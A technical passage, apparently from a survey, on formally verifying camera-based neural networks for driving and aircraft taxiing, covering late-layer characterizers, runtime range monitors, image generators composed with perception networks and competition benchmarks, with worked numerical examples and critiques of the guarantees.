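The method first splits the network at a late layer. The early part, f, turns an image x into a list of neuron values n = f(x). The late part, g, turns these values into the output, so N(x) = g(f(x)). In the query, φ is now a scene condition such as "the road bends strongly right", and ψ is a list of linear inequalities on the output that must all hold, such as y ≥ 0.8 for a steering value y. As before, the network is safe if the query has no solution.

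People label a set of training images with 1 if φ holds and 0 if it does not. Engineers then train an input property characterizer, h, a small classifier that takes the late-layer values n as its input instead of the pixels. It has to reproduce every label in its training set. To use it in a proof, Cheng and colleagues add an assumption they call perfect generalization:

h(f(x)) = 1 exactly when x satisfies φ, for every image x

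Nobody can check this, because "every image" includes images that no one has labelled. But the proof only requires h to output 1 for every road that bends right, since it leaves out any road for which h outputs 0. If h outputs 1 for a road that does not bend right, the solver has to cover an extra scene, which makes the proof harder but not wrong.

### Why the late layers are enough

Two lemmas let the solver ignore the early part of the network. Both rest on perfect generalization.

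**Lemma 1.** If no list of values n at all gives h(n) = 1 while g(n) satisfies ψ, the network is safe.

**Lemma 2.** Let S be a set that contains f(x) for every image x. If there is no n in S such that h(n) = 1 and g(n) satisfies ψ, then the network is safe.

To see why, suppose some image x showed a right bend and produced a forbidden output. Its late-layer values n = f(x) would lie in S, and h(n) would be 1 by the assumption. The late part computes the output from the same n, so g(n) would satisfy ψ, and n would be a solution to the solver's query. If the query has no solution, there is no such image. The argument works because the characterizer and the late part share their inputs. It doesn't depend on how f computes those inputs, so the query stays the same size however many neurons the early part has.

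The converse does not hold, because the solver may find values n that no image can produce, so even a complete verifier is complete only for the late part of the network.

Lemma 1 allows any values, which is usually far too loose. Propagating bounds from the pixels gives a smaller S for Lemma 2, but Cheng and colleagues found that this helped little. When they let every pixel take any value from 0 to 1, verification always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, and experts rejected them as too far from anything a camera would record.

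### Recorded ranges and the runtime monitor

Cheng and colleagues therefore replace S with a region S̃ built from the training data. In the simplest version, they run every training image through f and record each late neuron's lowest and highest values as a range, such as [−0.1, 0.6].

S̃ contains f(x) for every training image, but perhaps not for every image the car will encounter. The car therefore needs a runtime monitor, a check during driving that warns when an assumption behind the proof fails. This monitor compares each late neuron's value with its recorded range and warns if any value falls outside. This takes two comparisons per neuron, on values the network already computes.

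The proof now guarantees that the output is not forbidden whenever the monitor raises no warning and h outputs 1. A computer can check both conditions on every frame, so this guarantee does not depend on perfect generalization. That assumption is needed only to infer from "h outputs 1" that the road bends right, and the absence of a warning does not confirm that inference. Cheng and colleagues recommend the monitor even where there is no proof, because unusual values can indicate gaps in the training data or a car that has left its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to operate.

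A case with two late neurons shows how the pieces fit together. Let the recorded ranges be −0.1 to 0.6 for n₁ and 0 to 0.5 for n₂. The characterizer outputs 1, for "bends right", when n₁ ≤ n₂. The late part computes the steering value y = 2n₁ − n₂, where positive values mean left and 0.8 or more means far left. The solver looks for values that satisfy

−0.1 ≤ n₁ ≤ 0.6, 0 ≤ n₂ ≤ 0.5, n₁ ≤ n₂, 2n₁ − n₂ ≥ 0.8

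Writing y as n₁ + (n₁ − n₂) shows that y cannot exceed n₁ when n₁ ≤ n₂. And n₁ cannot exceed n₂, which is at most 0.5. So y is at most 0.5, and "far left" is impossible. The proof needs both the ranges and the characterizer:

| Constraints on n₁ and n₂ | Largest y | Example of "far left" |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges and characterizer | 0.5 | none |
| Characterizer only | no limit | n₁ = n₂ = 1 gives y = 1 |
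| Ranges only | 1.2 | n₁ = 0.6, n₂ = 0 gives y = 1.2 |

A stricter requirement would also forbid steering straight, so ψ would become y ≥ 0. The proof would then fail even with all the constraints in place, because n₁ = n₂ = 0.3 gives y = 0.3.

### The Audi study

Audi's network takes a camera image and computes the next waypoint and orientation for the vehicle to follow. It is a hot standby, a second system that runs alongside the main one and can take over. The data came from one segment of Germany's A9 motorway and covered different weather and lanes. The late layers contained only ReLUs and batch normalization, which after training is a fixed linear rescaling, so a mixed-integer solver could handle them exactly.

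Cheng and colleagues proved that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right, provided the monitor raises no alarm. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on such a road, and they suspect a limitation of the network. The two-neuron case illustrates another possible reason. The characterizer switches from 0 to 1 along the line n₁ = n₂, where the road only just counts as bending. Steering almost straight is correct there, so even a good network will tend to break a rule that forbids "straight" on every right bend. Labelling only strong bends as 1 would make the rule more reasonable, but the proof would no longer cover gentle ones.

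Some conditions could not be learned. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the trained characterizer did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain this with the information bottleneck, a theory that a network mapping a large input to a small output discards information the output does not need. A network trained to find the next waypoint may not need information about a car in the next lane, so little of it may remain in the late layers. This seriously restricts what φ can express, because the available conditions are roughly those the network already uses. Cutting the network earlier would preserve more information about the scene, but the solver would then have more layers to analyse.

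The paper describes all these results in words and does not report the number of labelled images, the solving times, or any characterizer's error rate beyond the comparison with a coin toss. It is good evidence that the method can run on an industrial network, but it gives little basis for judging how far to trust the resulting proof.

### Building tighter regions

Cheng and colleagues also found that separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose to prove anything useful. In those cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose that in the two-neuron case a value of −0.5 or less would make the car cut the corner of a right bend. The ranges allow n₁ = −0.1 with n₂ = 0.5, which gives y = −0.7, so the proof fails. If n₂ never exceeded n₁ by more than 0.3 in the training data, then y = n₁ − (n₂ − n₁) is at least −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, and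 the proof succeeds. The monitor then has to check the difference between each pair of neighbours too, which graphics processors do quickly.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, collect many other ways to build a monitor. Their standard range monitor adds a small margin δ on both sides:

lowest recorded value − δ ≤ nᵢ ≤ highest recorded value + δ

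A larger margin means fewer false alarms but a weaker proof. With a margin of δ, the largest steering value on a right bend in the two-neuron case becomes 0.5 + δ, so the "far left" proof holds only if δ is below 0.3.

A single box also covers the empty space between groups of recorded values. One remedy is to sort the values into clusters and give each cluster its own box. Suppose, in a different set of recordings, right bends gave n₁ from −0.1 to 0.15 with n₂ from 0.35 to 0.5, and left bends gave n₁ from 0.3 to 0.6 with n₂ from 0 to 0.2. The overall ranges are the same as before, but now even "straight or left" is impossible on a right bend. In the first box y is at most 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, and in the second n₁ is always larger than n₂, so the characterizer never outputs 1. The solver needs one query per box. The proof fails again once the recordings include gentle bends, which would form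 a third cluster around the line n₁ = n₂, where it failed before.

Some monitors in the tutorial are less suited to proofs, because the region in the solver's query must contain every n that the monitor accepts. One design reduces false alarms by tolerating a few neurons outside their ranges, so it would also accept values that the proof does not cover. Another records only which neurons were on or off, which places no upper limit on any value, so n₁ = n₂ = 1 would pass if both neurons had been on together in training. A third measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average value, adjusted for the neurons' spread and correlations. A limit on this distance gives an ellipsoid, which a linear solver can handle only if it is first enclosed in a shape with flat faces.

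The tightest region consists of a tiny box around the late-layer values of each training image, which Cheng used in the work on output tolerance. If the boxes extend by κ in every direction and the robust training loss is zero, then any image whose late-layer values fall in a training image's box gets an output within the tolerance Δ of the training image's label. No characterizer is needed, since each box has its own label. Cheng trained a lane-centre network with κ = 0.01 and Δ = 10. In practice the loss does not reach zero, so the guarantee does not hold for the whole training set. Cheng adds that even for a perfectly trained network, the guarantee does not cover scenes far from the training data.

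### Updating the region after an alarm

A tight region will produce alarms, some of them from ordinary scenes missing from the recordings. Engineers can then enlarge the region and prove the property again. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale car whose network took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and output the horizontal position of the next waypoint. They recorded the ranges of values at the layer after the convolutions, added a margin, let the car drive round a track, and widened the ranges whenever an image fell outside them. The proof covered all values within the ranges and used no scene condition.

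Much of the old proof can usually be kept. It consists of bounds for each layer, so it is enough to show that the widened ranges still produce values within the old bounds a layer or two later. In one small example, both inputs of a network originally run from −1 to 1, and interval arithmetic bounds a neuron in the second layer by 12. Widening the inputs to 1.1 raises that bound to 12.4, but an exact calculation puts the neuron's true maximum at 6.2. This is within the original bound of 12, so the old bounds for later layers still hold. In four cases on the car, checking the widened ranges took between 0.16 and 5.27 per cent of the original proof time.

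Someone should look at the image that triggered an alarm before widening the region, even if the new proof takes little compute. If the alarm came from a dirty lens or a scene outside the ODD, widening the ranges will keep the monitor from raising an alarm the next time, even though the output may remain formally safe.

### What missed scenes do to the guarantee

The other weak point is the characterizer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it will make mistakes, and they sort all inputs into four groups. The percentages here are invented for illustration:

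| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h outputs 1 | α = 18% | β = 5% |
| h outputs 0 | γ = 2% | 1 − α − β − γ = 75% |

The proof covers the top row, and the requirement does not apply to the bottom right cell. That leaves only the missed bends, γ, so Cheng and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, here 98 per cent. They also require the network's output to be safe for any training image the characterizer misses, which engineers can check by running the network on those images.

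The 98 per cent claim is correct for an image drawn at random from all driving, but it makes the gap in coverage on right bends hard to see. 80 per cent of those images show no right bend and satisfy the requirement automatically. The other 20 per cent show right bends, and the characterizer misses a tenth of them. A passenger on a right bend therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being in a scene the proof does not cover.

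The gap is wider for rare scenes. If one motorway image in 10,000 shows a pedestrian, a characterizer that missed every pedestrian would still have γ = 0.01 per cent. The stated guarantee would be 99.99 per cent, even though the proof would cover none of the images that show pedestrians.

The miss rate γ/(α + γ) is a better number to report. It equals one minus the recall, the share of relevant cases that a classifier catches. Measuring it requires fresh labelled images of the scene. If a characterizer caught all of 300 independent right bends, we could be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of them in general. Three hundred video frames from the same bend would be much weaker evidence, because they are not independent.

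A learned condition can have high precision but low recall. The related tool *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) uses decision trees to find conditions on neurons in late layers that imply a certain output, then tries to prove them with a solver. One of its rules for handwritten digits had a precision of 94.66 per cent on test images, so it was seldom wrong when it applied. Its recall was only 18.44 per cent, which means it did not apply to more than four fifths of the images it was supposed to describe. Another rule had 100 per cent precision and 78.18 per cent recall. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, in the last resort to one recorded image, where the proof is certain to succeed. A user therefore has to check how large the proven region is, as well as whether the proof succeeded.

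Even the miss rate can understate the risk, because the characterizer and the late part of the network receive the same values, so misses may coincide with steering errors. Suppose that glare on a wet road makes a right bend produce n₁ = 0.6 and n₂ = 0, values typical of a left bend. The characterizer outputs 0, the steering value is 1.2, and the monitor raises no alarm because both values are within their ranges. The car steers far left on a right bend, and the proof is still formally valid. This seems to me the most serious objection to the method, because the lemmas depend on this sharing of values, which also makes such failures likely.

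### Taking the condition from a separate network

One response is to decide the scene condition with a separate network, independent of the one under test. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call this a specification network. To verify that a car brakes at stop signs, one trains a second network to recognise stop signs in the camera image, then proves that whenever this network detects a stop sign, the driving network outputs "decelerate". They advise training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks as references.

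Keeping the two networks independent makes verification harder. Both start from the pixels, so the solver has to analyse both in full instead of only the late layers. Xie and colleagues worked with German traffic signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the specification network had three of five neurons each. For ten kinds of sign, with five pairs of networks each, they proved that the classifier gave the right label whenever the specification network detected the sign. They attributed this success to the low resolution. On handwritten digits, the same property failed in every case except one that ran out of time. A property of this form also holds trivially if the specification network never detects anything, so one should confirm that it does before relying on the proof.

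They also tried to restrict the proof to realistic images with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Images unlike the training data tend to come out distorted, so the input constraint allows only images that the autoencoder reproduces with little distortion. They then tried to prove that the classifier is confident on all such images, but the solver found counterexamples every time.

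Vision-language models offer a compromise. These models learn from captioned pictures to place images and texts in a common space, so that a picture lands near a sentence that describes it. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used one called CLIP to define scene concepts without labelling any images for them:

1. Write several captions for a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average CLIP's representations of them. The result is a direction q in CLIP's space.
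2. Fit a linear map with a constant term, z = Mn + d, that converts the late-layer values n of the network under test into CLIP's representation of the same image.
3. Count concept 1 as stronger than concept 2 if z has a smaller angle to q₁ than to q₂.

Comparing angles looks nonlinear, but the length of z appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is

z·q₁/|q₁| > z·q₂/|q₂|

which is a linear inequality in n, just like the condition n₁ ≤ n₂ in the two-neuron case. Mangal and colleagues show that verification again reduces to the late part of the network, and each query took a few seconds at most. An engineer can change the scene condition by writing new captions.

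The proof's reliability depends on how accurately the map translates a network's late-layer values into CLIP's representations. Mangal and colleagues tested a classifier of everyday photographs in ten classes, including cars and trucks but no road scenes. Their map explained about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's representations. In one case, the classifier misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it processed the image directly, but the classifier's translated late-layer values also indicated a ship. None of the concepts in the study, such as "metallic" and "wheels", tests whether CLIP can distinguish a right bend from a left one.

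The plane is an example of the shared failure described above, which is apparently not rare. A follow-up on the same kind of classifier, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), examined mistakes on images that CLIP classified correctly. In about 40 per cent of the ordinary mistakes, and about 90 per cent of those caused by adversarial changes to the image, the translated late-layer values already pointed to a wrong class. A scene condition computed from those values would probably have been wrong too.

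Mangal and colleagues also had difficulty choosing the region to verify. They mostly checked whether the classifier's answers were based on the right features, for instance whether "wheels" is always stronger than "ears" when the output is "truck". A box around the late-layer values of all images classified as trucks contained many violations. A box around only the correctly classified ones had smaller violations, and splitting the images into 11 boxes reduced them further, but the boxes without any violations contained a single image each. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like proofs of local robustness. They attribute many of the violations to unrealistic values inside the boxes, and they consider it an unsolved problem to describe mathematically all realistic inputs and no others.

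## Describing inputs with an image generator or camera model

Producing realistic images is much easier than writing constraints that only realistic images satisfy. Some researchers therefore place an image model in front of the perception network and verify the two as a single network. The input constraint then applies to the image model's inputs, which are physical quantities such as distance, lateral position or heading, plus a few latent variables. The latent variables are numbers that account for whatever else varies in the image, such as the lighting or the colour of the car ahead.

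Using an image generator slightly changes the requirement. An engineer wants to prove that a network gives the right answer for every image of a car 5 m ahead. Since nobody can define that set of images, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) replaces it with every image that one particular generator can produce for that distance.

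### Joining the two networks

The composition takes three steps:

1. Train or construct a generator G that turns a distance d and latent variables z into an image, x = G(d, z), in the format that the perception network N expects.
2. Connect each output of G to the matching input of N. The result, N(G(d, z)), is again a feed-forward network.
3. Give this longer network to the verifier, with ranges for d and z as φ and the forbidden outputs as ψ.

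The pixels are now values at an inner layer of the composed network, and the distance d and latent variables z completely determine them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, but with one distance and four latent variables, the composed network has five inputs. The network is larger, and the solver has to bound the generator's neurons as well. However, splitting the input ranges becomes practical again, as it is for control problems with a handful of inputs.

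Take a network that estimates the distance to the car in front. The query asks whether there is a distance between 20 and 21 m, and a setting of the four latent variables within ±0.1, for which the generator draws an image that makes the network estimate more than 23 m. In symbols:

20 ≤ d ≤ 21 and −0.1 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 0.1, for i = 1, …, 4

x = G(d, z) and d̂ = N(x)

d̂ ≥ 23

The first line is φ, the second is the composed network and the third is ψ. We write ψ with ≥ because solvers usually work with non-strict inequalities. This ψ forbids only overestimates, which would make the car brake too late. An underestimate such as 12 m would pass, so ruling out needless braking requires a second query.

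Two pixels are enough to work the query through. Let x₁ be a pixel at the edge of the car ahead, which brightens as the car recedes and covers less of it, and let x₂ be a pixel in the middle of the car's rear. Suppose that only the first latent variable, the lighting, affects them:

x₁ = 0.02d + 0.5z₁ and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.3z₁

The perception network uses the contrast between the two pixels to estimate the distance as d̂ = 50(x₁ − x₂) + 10. Substituting the generator's formulas gives d̂ = d + 10z₁, which is at most 21 + 1 = 22. The estimate cannot reach 23, so the property holds.

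The proof requires the two networks to be joined. If an engineer first computed the range of each pixel and then verified N on that pixel box, x₁ could be as high as 0.47 while x₂ was as low as 0.17, a combination that no single lighting produces, and the bound on d̂ would be 25. The result also depends on the range of the latent variables. With ±0.3 instead of ±0.1, the solver finds the counterexample d = 21, z₁ = 0.3, where the estimate is 24.

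### Aircraft taxiing

The best-known study of this kind, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), examined a network that keeps a Cessna near the centre of a runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of the NP-completeness result.) A camera on the wing films the runway, and software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network uses these pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ. The steering angle is −0.74 times the estimate of p minus 0.44 times the estimate of θ.

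Katz and colleagues trained their generator as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a state, here p and θ, and random latent variables into an image. The discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. They used 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200 m stretch of runway. Most verifiers could not handle the resulting generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to reproduce its images.

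The composed network has four inputs, p, θ and two latent variables, instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47°, and computed the smallest and largest steering angle that the network could produce in each cell. They then combined these ranges with a model of how the aircraft moves in a proof about its path along the runway.

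A benchmark in the verification competition uses the same composed network to check a property that relates outputs to inputs. It follows an idea from *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which approximates the network with a separate linear formula in each small region. Each query checks whether the network's output can differ from the formula by more than a stated margin. The file format could not express such a comparison at the time, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the four inputs unchanged to the end of the network, where a linear layer combines them with the output. According to Ladner and colleagues, nine tools solved all 60 queries in 2026, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

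The same technique improves the distance query. With d available at the output, ψ can be d̂ − d ≥ 2, an overestimate of at least 2 m. In the two-pixel case, d̂ − d = 10z₁, which is at most 1 at every distance, so one query covers the whole road ahead instead of one metre of it.

### A vehicle at a stated distance

The competition also has a driving version, which *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes and the 2026 edition reused. Its generator takes a distance and four latent variables and produces a 32×32 or 64×64 pixel image of a vehicle at that distance ahead of the camera. The discriminator trained with it also predicts the distance. Each query limits the generator's inputs to small ranges and checks whether the predicted distance stays within a slightly wider range centred on the same distance.

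In 2026 the two best tools each settled 20 of the 21 queries, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Each proof shows that the generator and the discriminator agree about the distance. These results are evidence about verifiers and, to some extent, the generator, because the discriminator is not a car's perception system.

Cai and colleagues used a similar generator to supply images to a braking controller, which sets the braking force as the car approaches a stopped vehicle. They divided all combinations of distance up to 60 m and speed up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. For one version of the controller, they proved that the car always stops in time in 2,669 cells, found failures by simulation in 3,463, and reached no conclusion in the other 3,868. Most of the inconclusive results arose because the analysis has to cover many control steps, and every few steps it enlarges the set of states the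 car might be in until the set fills whole cells.

The four latent variables in this study could vary only within ±0.01. If training drew them uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the taxiing study, only one random draw in a hundred million would fall within these limits. Katz and colleagues allowed ±0.8 for their two latent variables, which includes 64 per cent of all draws. The braking proofs therefore probably cover little more than one rendering of each distance. Cai and colleagues write that widening the latent ranges, among other improvements, still requires faster verification.

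### Learned weather and distortion

A generator can also start from a recorded image and change it. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses such a generator to describe changes such as snow or fog, for which nobody has a simple formula. The result is a perturbation set like those built from brightness or rotation, except that a network has learned the change from examples.

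They train a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of images, one clean and one changed. For a clean image x, two small networks compute a typical setting μ(x) of the latent variables and a spread σ(x). The perturbation set contains every image

G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) with ‖z‖ ≤ δ

The image x is fixed, so the only unknowns in the query are the entries of z. The number δ controls how far the change may differ from the typical change. Because σ(x) rescales δ, setting δ = 0.1 can allow different amounts of change for different images and generators.

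Most image generators end in an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. This function is curved, so verifiers enclose it between straight lines. Suppose v lies between 0 and 4. The line joining the curve's end points passes through 0.741 at v = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.881. A solver using this line as the lower limit may report a counterexample in which v = 2 and the pixel value is 0.75. The generator cannot produce 0.75 at v = 2, so Wu and colleagues replace the line with two that meet on the curve at v = 2, and run the solver again. They split a line this way only where a false counterexample has appeared, because a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 sigmoids.

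The refinement helped modestly. For fog on small photographs, it raised the average δ they could prove from 0.273 to 0.287 for one pair of networks. Results varied greatly between types of change. Of 100 photographs, they proved 97 robust to brightness changes at δ = 0.1 and 86 at δ = 0.5. For fog, the number fell from 84 to 11 between the same two values of δ. For handwritten digits distorted by shearing, it fell from 76 at δ = 0.1 to four at δ = 0.2. The paper illustrates its idea with a street sign in snow, but these experiments contain no road scenes.

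*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this method with randomized smoothing, which guarantees robustness only with a stated probability. The solver's conclusion about the generated images is certain, but how well those images match real fog is still a statistical question. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that if training goes well enough, the generator can, with high probability, come close to any real changed image with a small z.

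The competition's distribution-shift benchmark comes from this work and uses sheared digits. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 queries, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for eight, so networks of this size are no longer difficult for the better verifiers.

### Cameras built from geometry

For simple scenes, engineers can write the generator by hand. In an ideal pinhole camera, an object of width w at distance d appears f·w/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100, a car 1.8 m wide appears 9 pixels wide at 20 m and about 8.57 pixels wide at 21 m.

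The division by d is a problem, because a ReLU network can represent only functions made of straight pieces. The remedy is to do the division before the query. Let u = 180/d be the car's width in pixels, and write the input constraint as 8.57 ≤ u ≤ 9 instead of 20 ≤ d ≤ 21. If the car is centred in the picture, the share of the k-th pixel to the right of the centre that it covers is

ReLU(u/2 − k + 1) − ReLU(u/2 − k)

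For the fifth pixel, this share rises from 0.29 at 21 m to 0.5 at 20 m. Two ReLUs per pixel therefore reproduce the car's outline exactly. Their weights follow from the geometry, so they need no training.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, carry out this idea for an aircraft approaching a runway. Their scene consists of the runway's two edges, and each pixel is either 0 or 1. The aircraft's state has four numbers: its pitch angle, its altitude and its position across and along the runway. For each edge, they replace these with the image coordinates of the edge's two end points, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and a fifth number, ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. The fifth number makes the rest of the drawing linear. A point (i, j) of the image lies on one side of the edge or the other according to the sign of

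j(ζ₃ − ζ₁) − i(ζ₄ − ζ₂) + ζ₅

and the edge passes through a pixel if that pixel's corners lie on different sides.

The verifier then receives a range for each of the five numbers. These ranges include combinations that no aircraft position produces, because ζ₅ depends on the other four. A proof over the ranges is still valid, but a counterexample may be one of these impossible combinations.

The homographies used for camera motion also rely on exact geometry, but they warp a recorded photograph, whereas this camera model renders the scene from scratch. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) goes further by combining physical image formation with a learned estimator, which gives certified bounds on the error in estimated position and orientation.

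### Stochastic world models

A geometric camera model has inputs with a clear meaning but produces very simple images. A cGAN can produce richer ones, but nobody can tell what lighting or weather a latent value of 0.1 represents. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to combine meaningful inputs with richer images. They use a world model, which is a network trained to generate what a sensor would observe in an environment. The model is stochastic because one state can produce many images, depending on latent variables that are physical quantities.

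For colour driving scenes they use a single latent variable, the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. They recorded 240 simulated drives in one virtual town, noting the state of the car and the height of the sun for every frame, and trained the model to reproduce the frames. The state determines a coarse picture, which three further stages enlarge to 32 by 32 pixels. The sun's height then adjusts the result. Each channel h of the last internal picture becomes

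(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of the latent variable z. The same operation adjusts the final image. Lighting can thus brighten or dim the picture while its layout stays tied to the state.

This formula multiplies two unknowns, γ(z) and h, which was also an obstacle when combining contrast with noise. Akinwande and colleagues bound the product between flat surfaces using the McCormick relaxation, a standard method. If γ lies between 0 and 0.2 and h between 1 and 2, then at the midpoint the true product is 0.15 and the bounds allow anything from 0.1 to 0.2. Splitting the ranges tightens the bounds.

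They compared the models on frames they had kept out of their own training. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

| Scene | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Katz and colleagues' ReLU network | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
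| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Cai and colleagues' cGAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | Cai and colleagues' generator | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is more convincing, because the older generator did worse even though its training had included the test frames. In the colour driving comparison, the world model received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the older generator's latent variables stayed at their central values. Cai and colleagues also did not publish their training images, so their generator may have learned from somewhat different scenes. These differences may explain part of the gap in the driving rows.

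Akinwande and colleagues then returned to the 10,000 braking cells with an improved verification procedure:

| Generator | Verified by | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cGAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey cGAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

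The procedure resolved every cell for the older grey generator and just over 80 per cent for the world model. All but three of the unresolved cells had not yet been analysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full job would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Most of the failures are due more to physics than to perception. Even if the car braked from the first moment at about 7.9 m/s², the strongest braking in the benchmark, it could not stop in time from roughly 32 per cent of the combinations of distance and speed.

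The colour result also depends on using a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark, which has attention layers that are hard to bound. In 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m for the simpler network.

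### Images the generator cannot make

All these proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces an image of a wet road or a car with a trailer, the proof can succeed without covering either. Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise learned generators because researchers only test them on samples and have no formal guarantee that they match the camera. Akinwande and colleagues concede that their world model has the same limitation and that all its frames come from a simulator.

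Wu and colleagues reply that a failed proof yields a counterexample image, which engineers can inspect to see whether the generator or the classifier failed. The classifier needs work if it mislabels a clear picture of fog, while the generator needs more training data if the image is a smear. This works in practice. Katz and colleagues found in their first verification results that the generator often produced defective images near the limits of its latent variables, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8.

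Inspection is less useful for distances than for classes. In the two-pixel case with the wider latent range, the network estimated 24 m for a car that should have been 21 m away. To decide which network is wrong, someone has to judge how far away the car looks in the image. In an uncropped image 32 pixels wide, with a 90° field of view, a car 1.8 m wide covers 1.4 pixels at 21 m and 1.2 pixels at 24 m, and nobody could tell these apart by eye. Sometimes neither network is wrong. A car 1.6 m wide at 21 m has the same width in the image as one 2 m wide at 26.25 m, so no network could get both distances right from the width alone.

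The more serious limitation is that a successful proof produces no counterexamples to inspect. Inspecting counterexamples can reveal images that the generator renders badly, but not scenes that it cannot generate, because those scenes never appear as counterexamples.

Measuring fidelity addresses the missing images more directly. For each training image, Katz and colleagues used a verification tool to find the closest image that the generator could produce for the same state. This revealed a serious defect in another ReLU generator they had trained directly against the discriminator. It drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out images showing the dashes. However, the measurement can detect only omissions of recorded scenes, so a generator trained and tested on snow-free images of a single stretch of runway can score well even if it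 cannot draw snow.

The measured gap is currently too wide to close by allowing pixel noise around each generated image, a combination that Katz and colleagues name as future work. The colour world model has an RMSE of 0.118, so for at least some frames the pixel box around the model's image would need an ε of about 0.12 or more to contain the real image. In the Boeing study, the verifier could not prove any image robust at ε = 0.01.

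Engineers can check a geometric model directly by measuring the runway, calibrating the lens, and comparing the predicted position of each runway corner with a photograph. They can also see what the model leaves out. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's camera model draws only two runway edges, so the proof clearly doesn't cover skid marks, shadows or another aircraft on the runway. Adding such things by hand soon becomes impractical, and Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models unsuitable for complex scenes, which include most streets.

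## Stating which classifier and detector outputs are forbidden

A verification query combines an input constraint with a risk property ψ on the network's outputs. So far ψ has mostly been a single inequality, such as a limit on a steering value or a distance estimate. Classifiers and object detectors output many numbers, and a mistake such as a missed pedestrian depends on how those numbers relate to each other.

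### Forbidding every wrong label or only the dangerous ones

Local robustness forbids any wrong class from scoring at least as high as the right one. For a classifier of the 43 German road signs and an image of a stop sign, ψ is therefore

s₁ ≥ s_stop or s₂ ≥ s_stop or …, with one inequality for each of the 42 other signs

A solver can treat these linear inequalities as 42 separate queries with the same φ. The competition's file format suits this because it accepts any list of alternatives, each a group of inequalities that must all hold. Ladner and colleagues give "any of the other classes is predicted" as the standard example.

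Some of the 42 mistakes are much worse than others. A car that takes a stop sign for a no-entry sign will probably still stop, whereas one that reads a 70 km/h limit may drive straight into the junction. Engineers can therefore leave the less harmful confusions out of ψ. Suppose that a shadow covers a share t of a stop sign, with t between 0 and 1, and that three of the scores are

stop = 5 − 2t, no entry = 2 + 2t, limit = 1 + 2.5t

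There are at least three reasonable ways to write ψ, and they get different answers:

| Forbidden outcome | Inequalities | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes | no entry ≥ stop, or limit ≥ stop | counterexamples from t = 0.75 |
| The limit scores at least as high as stop | limit ≥ stop | counterexamples from t = 0.89 |
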